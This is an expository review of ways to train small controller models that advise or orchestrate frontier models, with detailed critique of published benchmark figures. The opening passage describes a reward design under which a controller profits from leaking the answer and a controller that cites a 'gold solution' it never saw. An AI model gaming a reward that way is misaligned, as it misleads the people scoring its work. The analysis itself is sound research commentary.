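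With the penalty used here, a leaked answer earns less than a good strategy but still much more than a strategy that fails without leaking. A controller that can solve the problem itself would therefore earn more by leaking the answer whenever it can't find a strategy that works. Lingam and colleagues mention an additional penalty as an alternative to the zero score, and a large enough one would remove this incentive. The format bonus β affects the advantages only while some of the eight strategies lack the block. Once they all have it, β raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels.

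Both stages seem to matter. The closed model's accuracy on school maths problems was 81 percent with a controller trained only with SFT and 94 percent after GRPO was added. But the controller also seems to have picked up a strange habit from its examples, which Sonnet wrote with access to solutions. In one strategy for a coding problem it had not trained on, it refers to what "the gold solution" uses, although it had no access to any solution.

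Koyluoglu avoids this kind of leak by restricting the teacher to a fixed list of fixes, none of which may name a particular entity, date or value. For each training input, a program runs the larger model under every available strategy and records which one scored best. The teacher, a model that can see the correct answer and these results, then chooses a fix from the list. Ties between strategies go to the default that adds nothing, so that the advisor doesn't learn to interfere when there is no benefit. The advisor is trained only by SFT on these choices.

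### Evolution for very small controllers

Some controllers write no text. The one in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directs seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. At each turn, it chooses a model and assigns it to plan, do the work or check the result. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights reads the conversation, and a small extra layer, called a head, turns its internal state into ten scores, one for each of the seven models and three roles. Training adjusts only the head's roughly 10,000 weights and a few thousand scaling factors inside the Qwen model.

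Reinforcement learning could train such a head, since the program knows the probability of every choice. But a run can take up to five turns, each with a call to a large model, and yields a single 0 or 1 at the end. Each weight has so little influence on that result that the estimated gradient is mostly noise. Xu and colleagues use an evolutionary method called separable CMA-ES instead:

1. The program starts from one set of weights, the parent.
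2. It makes about 32 variants by adding random noise to every weight.
3. It runs each variant 16 times and averages the rewards.
4. It ranks the variants and combines the best of them into a new parent, with the highest-ranked counting most.
5. It adjusts how much noise to add to each weight, then repeats the process.

"Separable" means that the method keeps a separate noise level for each weight but doesn't track how weights interact. Tracking those interactions for 10,000 weights would require about 50 million values. Ignoring them is reasonable here because the ten scores turned out to be fairly independent. A much sparser head, in which each score depended on its own tenth of the internal state, still worked moderately well.

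One generation takes 32 × 16 = 512 runs, so the budgets that Xu and colleagues discuss, from 1,500 to 40,000 runs, allow roughly 3 to 78 generations. Their analysis predicts that evolution beats random search even over a few generations, but that it converges steadily only after about as many generations as there are weights, which is far more than any of these budgets allow.

In a comparison of training methods, the evolved coordinator solved 88.0 percent of a set of competition maths problems. Random search reached 79.4 percent, SFT 78.6 percent and REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, 45.9 percent. On coding problems, SFT came much closer, scoring 59.2 percent to the evolved coordinator's 61.5 percent. REINFORCE had barely learned to prefer one model over another, so it is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show how GRPO would have done. SFT's drawback is that it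 needs examples of good choices, and 7 models and 3 roles give 21 options per turn and more than four million possible sequences over five turns.

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. Sakana AI, the Japanese company where most of the Trinity team works, first trained its Fugu controller on single-step questions. It ran every worker on each question several times and turned the average scores into target probabilities. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the targets might be 73, 27 and 0.1 percent, depending on a temperature setting. The controller learns from these targets that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which a single "best" label would not show.

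Evolution then refined the controller on long coding tasks, where the only signal was whether the whole task succeeded. Sakana AI found this more stable than further SFT on the same tasks. This may be partly because evolution started from a controller that already chose sensibly and needed only small corrections.

Sakana AI used GRPO to train Fugu-Ultra, the more powerful version, which writes whole workflows as text. A workflow that the program can't parse earns 0, a valid workflow with a wrong answer earns 0.5, and one with a correct answer earns 1. If all eight workflows in a group are valid and two give correct answers, the advantages are again +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the rest. The half point therefore helps the controller learn the format but has no effect once every workflow in a group is valid.

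The choice of method seems to depend on the size of the controller's output. Evolution suits a head with a few thousand weights when the result is yes-or-no and runs are too expensive to repeat often. A controller that writes text has billions of weights and makes hundreds of token choices per answer. The gradient of each choice provides GRPO with much more information than a ranking of 32 variants would.

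### Finding the advice that mattered

On a long task, a controller may give advice ten times before it receives one reward. GRPO assigns the same advantage to all ten pieces of advice. This creates a credit assignment problem: if the first nine were good and the last one made the task fail, training discourages all ten. Matryoshka largely avoids this by checking each piece of advice separately, and *ExecTune* by writing only one strategy per problem, but neither approach suits an agent that receives no reward until the end.

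Agrawal and colleagues describe an agent that books flights. It searches well without help but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number, so the booking fails. A model that reviews the failed attempt may suggest looking up the number. It may also give more detailed advice about searching, which sounds reasonable but would change nothing.

AdviSD keeps GRPO and adds a second source of training. After an imperfect run, a reviewing model flags up to five decisions and suggests improvements. The program keeps a flagged piece of advice only if it clearly changed the controller's own prediction of the closed model's response. To set the threshold, the program swaps in advice from unrelated tasks before training begins and measures how much that changes the prediction. Real advice must have a larger effect than 95 percent of these substitutes. Decisions to stay silent skip the test,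 since there is no advice to remove.

For each decision that remains, a copy of the controller with the reviewer's feedback in its prompt serves as the teacher. The controller in training gets only the original input and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Unlike the single reward, these probabilities can indicate which words to change.

Agrawal and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that keeping the other corrections can hold the controller back, even though they are often sensible. Suppose the controller chooses between a helpful piece of advice and a useless one. Where the choice matters, the teacher prefers the helpful advice by 80 to 20. Where it makes no difference, the teacher is neutral, at 50 to 50. Both kinds of correction change the same weights, and a controller that learns from corrections alone settles at the average of the teacher's preferences,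 measured in log-odds. It ends up choosing the helpful advice 67 percent of the time if half of the corrections are neutral, and 78 percent of the time if a tenth are. The problem grows during training, because the controller learns to prevent the avoidable failures, and the unavoidable ones make up a growing share of the corrections.

The experiments are consistent with this, though they can't confirm that the mechanism is the same. On a test of tool use with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a controller trained with GRPO alone scored 61.4 percent. Learning from the corrections AdviSD selected raised the score to 67.8, compared with 62.7 for all the corrections and 62.9 for a random selection of similar size. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score was 58.9 with GRPO alone, 63.1 with AdviSD's selection, 59.7 with all the corrections and 60.6 with a random selection. For both models, training on the corrections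 that AdviSD would have discarded gave slightly lower scores than GRPO alone.

A model trained to predict the final reward from the current position can also provide feedback in the middle of a task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses such a predictor as the controller. At each step, the closed model proposes several actions, and the predictor gives more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. The predictor doesn't have to generate advice, but like a ranker, it is limited to the actions the closed model proposes.

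### Noisy rewards and tasks without a checkable answer

The closed model's output varies, so it may succeed with bad advice or fail with good advice. Suppose one piece of advice leads to a correct tax return 60 percent of the time and another does so 40 percent of the time. If the program tests each once, the better advice gets the higher reward in only 36 percent of cases. The two tie in 48 percent, and the worse advice gets the higher reward in 16 percent.

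Averaging the reward over several answers to each piece of advice reduces the noise. Using four answers halves the typical error in the estimated reward but requires four times as many calls to the closed model. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging but decided it was too expensive. With ordinary rewards, the noise slows training but doesn't systematically favour bad advice, so the extra calls may be better used on new inputs.

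*ExecTune*'s penalty for making the closed model worse is more sensitive to noise. If the closed model succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without a strategy, comparing one run with the strategy to one without will still show a loss 24 percent of the time. Gains are equally frequent, but the reward formula doesn't use them to offset the losses, so single comparisons would penalise harmless strategies. *ExecTune* avoids most of this by defining the penalty with average rewards, but accurate averages again require more calls.

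All these methods need a way to score the closed model's output. When there is no correct answer to compare with, another language model usually does the scoring. Asawa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a review had the reading level that a simulated user preferred. For worked maths solutions, GPT-4.1 mini checked two style preferences, and the reward was 0.4 for meeting one and 1 for meeting both. Judging was easy here because the researchers had written the preferences down. Without a written description, real users would have to rate the results themselves. The review-length experiment used 450 prompts and five passes, with eight reviews per prompt in each pass. That makes 18,000 reviews, or 3,600 for each simulated user. Few people would rate that many, so a controller for a real person would have to learn from much less feedback or from a model of that person's taste.

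Professional work often has no single right answer, but experts can list its requirements. Koyluoglu's main test consists of financial research questions, each with an expert-written checklist, and an answer's score is the share of items it satisfies. SFT needs these scores only once, when the program compares the strategies. Reinforcement learning would need new scores throughout training, and each run of the research agent takes about four minutes.

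Koyluoglu tried reinforcement learning for this advisor, but it brought no improvement. Koyluoglu chose among saved versions of the SFT advisor by measuring how much each one's advice improved the larger model's performance on held-out questions, rather than how closely the advice matched the teacher's.

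## How much does written advice improve a closed model?

Trained advice improved closed models on most of the tasks that researchers tried, by about one percentage point to more than twenty. The measured gain depends heavily on the comparison. A controller adds a second model, more computation and sometimes extra attempts, so a comparison with the closed model alone measures the combined effect of all these. To isolate the effect of training, researchers also have to test an untrained controller in the same set-up. A user deciding whether to build a controller will want a comparison with something cheaper, such as a few solved examples in the prompt.

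Together, the experiments on Matryoshka Pilot, Advisor Models and *ExecTune* include all of these comparisons. Their controllers had 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and many of their closed models date from 2024.

### Plans for household chores

Li and colleagues tested planning in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their controller, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, wrote a high-level plan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned it into actions. According to the latest version of the paper, this system completed 129 of 134 tasks, or 96.27 percent. An earlier version gave 128 tasks, or 95.52 percent. The best system without a controller, AdaPlanner, completed 118 tasks, or 88.06 percent. It has GPT-3.5 Turbo write and revise its own plan.

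The percentages for each type of chore correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Type of chore | Tasks | AdaPlanner | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Clean an object | 31 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Heat an object | 23 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| Cool an object | 21 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
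| Move two objects | 17 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All | 134 | 118 | 109 | 129 |

Training added 20 successes, 16 of them on tasks involving the lamp. Chores of one type need nearly the same plan, so a controller that repeatedly gets one step wrong can fail almost all of them, and correcting that error can fix all those failures. The 134 tasks are therefore not independent tests of planning. The lead over AdaPlanner comes entirely from two types of chore.

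The gain also depended on the controller. When Li and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5, a model of similar size, training raised the number of completed tasks from 112 to 119, just one more than AdaPlanner. When they kept Llama but used a different training method, with settings they describe as sub-optimal, the system completed 124.

Retries explain little of the result. The closed model could revise its actions up to eight times after feedback from the environment, but the trained system still succeeded on more than 95 percent of tasks with only one attempt.

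### Untrained advice can do harm

The untrained Llama controller completed nine fewer tasks than AdaPlanner, which had no controller. GPT-4o mini, a more capable planner, did even worse. When it wrote the plans for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pair completed only 77 tasks, including one of the 18 with the lamp and 14 of the 31 that involved cleaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 107 when it wrote its own plans in the same two-part arrangement, so a good general-purpose model doesn't automatically write plans that another model can use.

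The tax task showed the same pattern. An untrained controller lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8 to 52.0 percent, and training the controller raised it to 76.8 percent. More than half of the gain from training therefore only recovered the accuracy lost by adding the untrained controller.

All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8 percent, which suggests that Asawa and colleagues ran each of the 25 test cases five times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the scores, but it can't show how the controller would do with different taxpayers. The controller also trained on only 75 cases, which it went through 40 times.

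Untrained advice sometimes helps. In all three of Lingam and colleagues' tests, it raised the closed model's score by between 2.6 and 6.1 points. Their prompt let the closed model ignore the advice if it had a better approach, which may have limited the damage when the advice was bad.

### School maths

Li and colleagues and Lingam and colleagues both used GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems with 1,319 in its test set. Li and colleagues also used GSM-Hard, which has similar problems with more awkward numbers. Li and colleagues' controller split each problem into smaller ones, and the closed model wrote a program to solve them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

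| Set-up | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | GSM-Hard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM-Hard, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, no controller | 80.9 | 93.2 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Writing and repairing a program, no controller | 86.4 | 94.3 | 70.1 | 77.4 |
| Untrained Llama controller | 89.6 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Trained Llama controller | 93.1 | 96.4 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Untrained Qwen controller | 93.2 | 96.1 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
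| Trained Qwen controller | 93.6 | 96.4 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

Training the Llama controller raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by more than three points on both tests. With GPT-4o mini, the trained controller beat the untrained one by 1.0 and 2.1 points, or about 13 and 28 problems, and differences that small could be chance. GPT-4o mini had less room to improve, at least on GSM8K. Li and colleagues trained the controller with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its guidance may also have suited that model better.

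Training the Qwen controller raised GPT-4o mini's score by only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on GSM-Hard, or about four problems and one problem respectively. Qwen was already good at splitting up maths problems. Without training, it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly more than the trained Llama controller did. On these tests, then, a user could have gained as much by switching to Qwen as by training Llama.

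Much of the improvement on GSM-Hard came from the simpler change of having GPT-4o mini write a program and let a computer do the arithmetic. This raised its score from 50.0 percent, when it reasoned in words, to 74.8 percent. Letting it repair faulty programs raised the score to 77.4 percent, and adding the trained controller raised it to 80.1 percent.

Even the lead over the program-writing baseline may not be entirely due to the controller. Both systems gave the closed model up to six chances to repair a program that failed to run. But Li and colleagues also let their system try again when the program did not "produce the expected answer", and let the controller split up the problem a second time. If "expected" means correct, the system could check its work against the correct answer, which a user with a new problem would not have. Trained and untrained controllers presumably had the same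 advantage, so comparing them is still fair.

### A cheap model that overtakes an expensive one

*ExecTune* had a more striking result on GSM8K. With a trained Qwen controller of 1.7 billion weights, Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 70.89 to 93.56 percent and overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger and more expensive model. For programming, Lingam and colleagues used the older Claude 3 Haiku. They trained the controller on 800 short problems from KodCode and tested it on 200 held-out KodCode problems and the 164 short problems in HumanEval.

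| Set-up | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Untrained Qwen model alone | 73.4 | 47.5 | 71.4 |
| Closed model with three similar solved examples | 76.0 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| Closed model with untrained controller | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Closed model with controller trained by the Advisor Models recipe | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Closed model with controller trained by *ExecTune* | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
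| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

On GSM8K, the small Qwen model scored higher alone (73.39 percent) than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the closed model it was meant to help (70.89 percent). Claude 3.5 Haiku's score looks too low. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 80.9 percent in Li and colleagues' experiments with three worked examples in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 76.0 percent even with three worked examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku is unlikely to be that much worse at school maths, so the prompt or the marking probably lowered its score. Lingam and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could be marked wrong. Some of the 22.67-point gain may therefore come from problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku could already solve.

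The controller may also have done much of the maths. The untrained Qwen controller solved 968 problems alone and 969 with the closed model. The totals don't show whether these were the same problems, but one would expect similar totals if the closed model mostly followed the controller's reasoning. *ExecTune* penalises strategies that contain the final answer, but a strategy can still work through nearly the whole problem and leave only the last sum. Testing the trained controller alone would help show how much the closed model added after training, but Lingam and colleagues report a solo score only for the untrained Qwen model.

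The KodCode result is better evidence that the two models complement each other. The Qwen model alone solved fewer than half of the problems and Claude 3 Haiku alone solved 69 percent, but together they solved 84 percent. The controller had learned from strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the pair also benefited from that much stronger model's knowledge. The pair effectively tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading by 0.67 points, or about one problem.

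On HumanEval, the pair solved 150 problems, compared with 120 for Claude 3 Haiku alone and 138 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The controller had trained on other problems, so it must have learned something more general than the answers to KodCode. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a Qwen model from 2025 could have seen solutions to it in pretraining. The solved examples from the KodCode training set helped on KodCode but lowered the HumanEval score by 4.5 points.

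Lingam and colleagues also tested Advisor Models by training one controller with Asawa and colleagues' recipe. It scored 11 points higher than the untrained controller on GSM8K and almost 7 points higher on KodCode, but solved only one more problem on HumanEval. The recipe therefore works for another team with another provider's closed model, though its benefit didn't carry over to new programming problems. Lingam and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had no particular reason to get the best results from this one. They also didn't repeat the tax or Kalamang experiments.

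*ExecTune* reports in its summary an improvement of up to 9.2 percent over earlier methods. In its results, the improvements over the Advisor Models recipe are 8.95 points on GSM8K, 4.71 on KodCode and 11.58 on HumanEval. None of these matches the summary's figure, and the HumanEval improvement exceeds it.

A more important limit is the choice of models and tasks. Lingam and colleagues picked closed models that were cheap and left room for improvement, and all their tasks need just one strategy and one answer. *ExecTune*'s results don't cover using tools, remembering earlier steps or recovering from mistakes, all of which an agent has to do when it works for an hour.

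### A rare language and unstated preferences

Asawa and colleagues got similar results on Kalamang with two different controllers. The trained Qwen controller brought GPT-4o mini to 45.8. With advice from a Llama controller, GPT-4o mini scored 32.6 on the 50 test passages before the controller was trained and 42.5 after. Unlike the gains on school maths, this gain doesn't depend on starting with a weak open model.

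According to the first version of the paper, from 2025, the Kalamang controller gave several complete translations and the closed model chose among them. The tax controller often solved the whole problem, and the closed model repeated the solution with few or no changes. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising". The user still gets a better translation, but in these cases the small model has learned the task and the large one contributes less than the word "advice" suggests. The same Kalamang controller raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 40.2 to 45.1, almost the same score that GPT-4o mini reached with it. The similar scores would make sense if the controller's translations largely determined the result.

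When people's preferences are unstated, the small model only has to learn what each person wants, and the closed model can write the review. In the first version of the experiments, which used GPT-4o mini, the trained system scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching five simulated users' preferred lengths and matched the preferred reading level every time. GEPA, which searches for a single fixed prompt, scored about 0.47 for length and matched the reading level 58 percent of the time, and neither of its results was distinguishable from no optimisation.

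With five users, the controller had only five preferred lengths to learn, so Asawa and colleagues repeated the length experiment with 100 users. Each had a random preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words and only ten training prompts. The average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.85. A single review earns 0.62 if it misses the preferred length by 61 percent, and 0.85 if it misses by 18 percent. The controller learned from about 800 scored reviews per user, compared with 3,600 in the five-user experiment, so more training might have improved it further.

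A fixed prompt that listed all the users' true preferences scored only 0.63. This is surprising because GPT-4o mini just had to find the right name in a list. A stronger model might well manage it, and a few lines of code could look up the name and put only that user's preference in the prompt. A trained controller is a complicated way to store preferences that someone already knows, but it can discover them from scores when nobody has written them down.

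Simulated users with one fixed preference are much simpler than real people. Li and colleagues used LaMP, a benchmark based on people's past choices and writing. Their Llama controller read a person's records and wrote a summary, which GPT-4o mini used to answer a question about that person. The test sets have 1,274 to 2,500 questions.

| Task | No records | Four relevant records in the prompt | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
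|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers an author would cite (percent correct) | 51.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| A journalist's category for an article (percent correct) | 65.5 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| A viewer's tag for a film (percent correct) | 41.3 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| A customer's product rating (average error in stars) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| A journalist's headline (word overlap with the original) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

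The trained controller beat the untrained one on every task, but most of the gain over the first column came from using the person's records. Putting four relevant records in the prompt, with no controller, did nearly as well as the trained controller on citations and slightly better on ratings. The trained controller led by two to three points on news categories and film tags, but it received up to 120 articles or 150 films per person, while the simple method supplied four. A fairer test of the summaries would give GPT-4o mini the same records directly.

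### The headline results with frontier models

The best-known claims for Advisor Models are about stronger closed models. In their abstract on the ICML 2026 website, Asawa and colleagues state that controllers improved GPT-5's performance on tax tasks by 71 percent and cut the number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took to fix software bugs by 24.6 percent. Each controller had learned to give advice by working with a cheaper model from the same provider.

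The 71 percent is a relative gain. GPT-5's accuracy rose 22.4 percentage points, from 31.2 to 53.6 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8 percent without advice, so a user would have done better to switch to that cheaper model and skip the controller. GPT-5 is the stronger model on most tasks, so its low starting score suggests a problem with the prompt or the settings. A controller that happens to correct such a problem can look very effective.

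Asawa and colleagues replaced this result in the May 2026 version of the paper. GPT-5.2's accuracy now rises from 67.2 to 85.6 percent, a relative gain of 27.4 percent. The gain is smaller than 71 percent, but the result is more convincing because the unaided model starts from a plausible score and the final accuracy is higher than in any of the earlier tax experiments. The 18.4-point difference is still equivalent to fewer than five of the 25 test cases.

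The other headline claim has not changed, although it doesn't match the paper's own figures. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps per bug to 26.3, a 17 percent reduction. The 24.6 percent reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4. The controller saved about five steps per bug with either model.

All of these bugs came from problems built around one Python library, Tenacity, which Asawa and colleagues chose for its manageable size. In one example, the controller responded to a bug report about a "statistics" property before training with a four-part plan and sample code for a fix. After training, it told the closed model to search the code for the word "statistics" and gave the exact command. That advice is sensible for any codebase, but the controller was trained on 56 bugs from this one and might save fewer steps in code it had never seen.

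GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and providers have since released several stronger models. The AdviSD experiments used two newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and better controller training still raised both models' scores.

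## Can a small model direct a team of frontier models?

Small controllers can direct much larger models, and in several tests the team scored higher than its best member. The lead was usually a few points and shrank when the members could reason at full length. A controller that advises a single model can improve its answers only if it has something useful to add. A team can also improve results because models from different providers fail on different questions.

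Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 questions and model B solves 75, including 65 that A also solves. Then A alone solves 15 questions, B alone solves 10, and neither solves the remaining 10. A controller that always picked a model with the right answer would solve 90. The choice matters only on the 25 questions that exactly one model solves. If the controller picks correctly on 70 percent of those, the team solves 65 + 17.5 = 82.5 questions on average, 2.5 more than A.

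Always picking A would be correct on 15 of the 25 disputed questions, or 60 percent. A controller that picks correctly less often than that would score lower than A alone, and a coin toss would average only 77.5. The task gets harder when one model is clearly better. If B solved only 67 questions, 65 of which A also solved, the highest possible score would be 82, and the controller would have to pick correctly more than 88 percent of the time to beat A.

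This ceiling applies only to a controller that picks between finished answers. Workers can also build on each other's output. In an example from Sakana AI, the models were asked about the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III. Gemini 3.1 Pro got a defence statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule, so picking either answer would have failed. A second call to Gemini compared the two attempts and combined the correct parts.

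### The Conductor writes a workflow

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a complete workflow before any worker starts. Each step consists of a subtask in ordinary language, the number of the worker that will do it, and an access list that determines which earlier answers that worker receives.

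In one of their examples, the task is to count the "complete" subarrays of a list of numbers, meaning the unbroken stretches that contain every distinct number in the list. For the list 1, 2, 1, the answer is 3: the first two numbers, the last two, and the whole list. The Conductor wrote this workflow:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm to count the complete subarrays | Empty |
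| 2 | Model 0 | Implement the previous worker's algorithm in Python | All earlier answers |

The program runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's output. This format allows very different arrangements. For example, if the first three steps have empty access lists, three workers attempt the problem independently, and a fourth step with access to all three answers can compare them.

The reward is the same 0, 0.5 or 1 later used to train Fugu-Ultra, and it does not penalize long workflows. The Conductor could use up to five steps but averaged three. It typically used two workers for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and three or four for programming problems.

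The Conductor also learned in training which model suits which job. Its workers were the seven that Trinity uses, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For contest programming, it had Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than its early attempts to use GPT-5 as the planner. On several problems from BigCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-5 broke strict formatting rules when it did the final check, and giving that step to a much smaller open model fixed the problem.

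Nielsen and colleagues tested the system with limited and full budgets. With limited budgets, each worker used its minimum reasoning setting and could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer. With full budgets, the workers could reason as much as their providers allowed. Four of the seven benchmarks resembled the Conductor's training problems. The table gives the results for the other three: AIME 2025 (competition maths), BigCodeBench (coding) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

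| Set-up | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited budget, best single worker (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.7 | 35.1 | 75.3 | 52.3 |
| Limited budget, Conductor | 66.7 | 37.8 | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| Full budget, best single worker (GPT-5) | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Full budget, Conductor | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |

The Conductor led by 9.6 points with limited budgets and by 4.3 with full ones. Most of this drop comes from AIME, where the lead fell from 20 points to 2.5, which is less than one of the 30 problems. The Conductor's workflow of several steps probably makes up for some of the reasoning that the limits prevented. GPT-5 scored 46.7 on AIME with a limited budget, and letting it reason fully added 44 points, more than twice what the Conductor added. Anyone who has limited their model this way would do better to remove the limit before building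 an orchestrator.

The best single worker also varies by benchmark. With full budgets, someone who used GPT-5 for AIME and Gemini for the other two would average 71.0, which is 1.9 points below the Conductor. About half of that lead comes from GPQA Diamond, where the Conductor correctly answered about five more of the 198 questions than Gemini did. Across all seven benchmarks in the full-budget test, the Conductor averaged 77.3 and GPT-5 averaged 74.8.

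The Conductor writes its plan without seeing any of the workers' output, so it can't react if a worker does badly. Nielsen and colleagues therefore trained a version that can call itself, read the result of its first workflow and write another. On BigCodeBench, this version responded to GPT-5's poor results by giving more of the work to Claude and Gemini. With limited budgets, its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0, about three more problems out of 148.

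### Choosing models or writing instructions

Trinity's controller can react after every turn, but it only picks a model and a role. The program supplies the instructions, using a standard prompt for planning, doing the work or checking it. The model in the planning role can also criticise the work so far. The process ends when the model in the checking role accepts the answer or the turns run out.

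In one set of tests, Trinity and the Conductor used the same seven models under the same limits, so their results are comparable. On the three benchmarks above, Xu and colleagues report averages of 61.9 for the Conductor, 54.2 for Trinity and 52.3 for Gemini alone. Trinity's gain on AIME was a single problem. The written instructions may account for much of the Conductor's advantage, although its controller is also more than ten times as large as Trinity's and was trained differently.

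A second comparison supports this explanation. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion weights, which learned to use the workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger Conductor still did better on contest programming, which they attribute to its more specific instructions.

Xu and colleagues also tested Trinity with parts removed. The full system averaged 70.4 on four benchmarks that resembled its training tasks. Without the roles, the average fell to 67.0. When they kept the roles but gave every turn to GPT-5, the best single model in that arrangement, the average fell to 66.0, so using several models added more than four points.

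However, most of that advantage could come from knowing which model is best at which benchmark. If every turn went to GPT-5 on the programming and general-knowledge tests and to Gemini on the other two, the average would be 69.1, 1.4 points below Trinity. On RLPR, a test of general reasoning, Gemini scored 43.0 when it played every role, compared with 40.7 for the whole team.

Trinity's controller could easily have learned such a rule. A simple classifier identified without error which of the four benchmarks a question came from, based on the controller's internal state. Xu and colleagues think this clear separation is why such a small controller works. The separation also makes the test easier than everyday use, where requests don't come from four distinct collections. On the four benchmarks it hadn't trained on, Trinity beat every individual worker on three by small margins and tied with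 Claude on the fourth.

### Fugu and Fugu-Ultra

Sakana Fugu is the commercial successor to both systems. Sakana AI's June 2026 announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes it as a team of models that customers use through a single API. Customers therefore can't train the orchestrator or see its weights, so Fugu is itself a closed model.

The basic version, called Fugu, simplifies Trinity by dropping the roles. At each turn, a small head scores each available worker, and the chosen worker receives the request. The orchestrator doesn't have to write anything first, so the answer arrives about as quickly as it would from a direct call.

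During a long task, Fugu can change workers after every tool result. In one test, GPT-5.5 set up a software project and tried to merge two versions of the code. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the earlier work and resolved the conflict. The new worker sees what the previous one did, but presumably not its private reasoning, which the providers withhold.

Fugu-Ultra extends the Conductor to workers that use tools. This creates a problem that doesn't arise when each worker writes a single answer. If every worker could see all earlier tool calls, the first one to explore a problem might set the direction for the rest. Sakana AI calls this "orchestration collapse". To prevent it, Fugu-Ultra isolates the workers within a workflow. Each worker sees its own tool calls, and it sees another worker's answer only if its access list includes that answer.

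A bug from Teleport, an open-source program for managing access to servers, illustrates the benefit. Opus followed an error message through the server code but couldn't find the cause. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 examine the problem from scratch, and GPT-5.5 traced it to a timing error in the user's program. Opus used this finding to write the fix.

Fugu-Ultra lets workers see the tool calls from earlier workflows, such as those that handled the user's previous request, so that each new worker in a long conversation doesn't have to read the same files again. It hides only the calls that other workers make during the current workflow.

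Sakana AI compared both versions with three of their workers: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The last column gives the highest score among the three.

| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT) |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
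| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contest programming) | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) |
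| Long Context Reasoning (questions on long documents) | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on three. It led clearly on SWE-Bench Pro, by 4.5 points, but its 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to five questions out of 2,500. Across all eleven benchmarks, it averaged 1.5 points more than whichever worker did best.

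The basic Fugu shows that a poor choice of worker can outweigh the benefits of a team. On SWE-Bench Pro, it scored ten points lower than Opus alone, so sending every bug to Opus might have worked much better. It also scored below the best worker on three other benchmarks, including MRCRv2, where the gap was about eight points.

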